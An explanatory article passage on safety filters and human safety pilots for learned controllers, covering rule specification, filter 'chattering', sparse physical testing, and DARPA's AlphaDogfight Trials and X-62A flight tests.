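The written rule matters as much as the model. A car can satisfy the rule "never collide" by staying parked, and an overly cautious filter may let the policy do little else. The rule can also be impossible to guarantee, since another driver may hit the car from behind whatever it does. Engineers therefore often prove something weaker, such as that the machine will never cause an accident, or that it will be stationary when one happens.

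Switching between policy and filter can make a machine harder to predict. Oh and colleagues mention earlier reports of "chattering", in which a filter repeatedly overrides unsafe actions output by a policy that doesn't account for it.

There is still little experience with these filters outside simulation. Krasowski and colleagues' survey found 47 studies of reinforcement learning with hard guarantees, only a few of which included physical experiments. In one of them, the Munich group ran a projection filter on a small model racing car. On real roads, developers more often limit which decisions are learned. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025) report in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* that learned planners mostly choose the route or manoeuvre, while conventional methods plan the detailed movement and act as a safety layer.

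### Learned controllers in a fighter aircraft

Test pilots have also served as the safeguard for learned controllers. In August 2020 the American defence research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. The company Heron Systems won with a program it had trained using reinforcement learning. The program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gunfights.

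The program had exact information about its opponent's position and was very good at head-on gun attacks. Pilots avoid these attacks in training because they risk a collision, but a collision in a simulator harms no one. The result shows that the program was better than a single pilot over five fights under these conditions.

DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that engineers can change its handling through software. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the controller off, and DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

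The team tested the controllers in simulation first, then in flight, starting with defensive manoeuvres and progressing to attacks in which the two aircraft flew towards each other. DARPA reported 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. It did not disclose who won the dogfights, and its April 2024 announcement described no formal proof about the learned controllers.

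A safety pilot works like a replacement filter, but relies on human judgement and reaction time. DARPA said that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. The test record is also short, at 21 flights. Even if the safety pilots had never intervened, the rule of three would show only that they would need to intervene on fewer than about one flight in seven, provided the software had stayed the same throughout.
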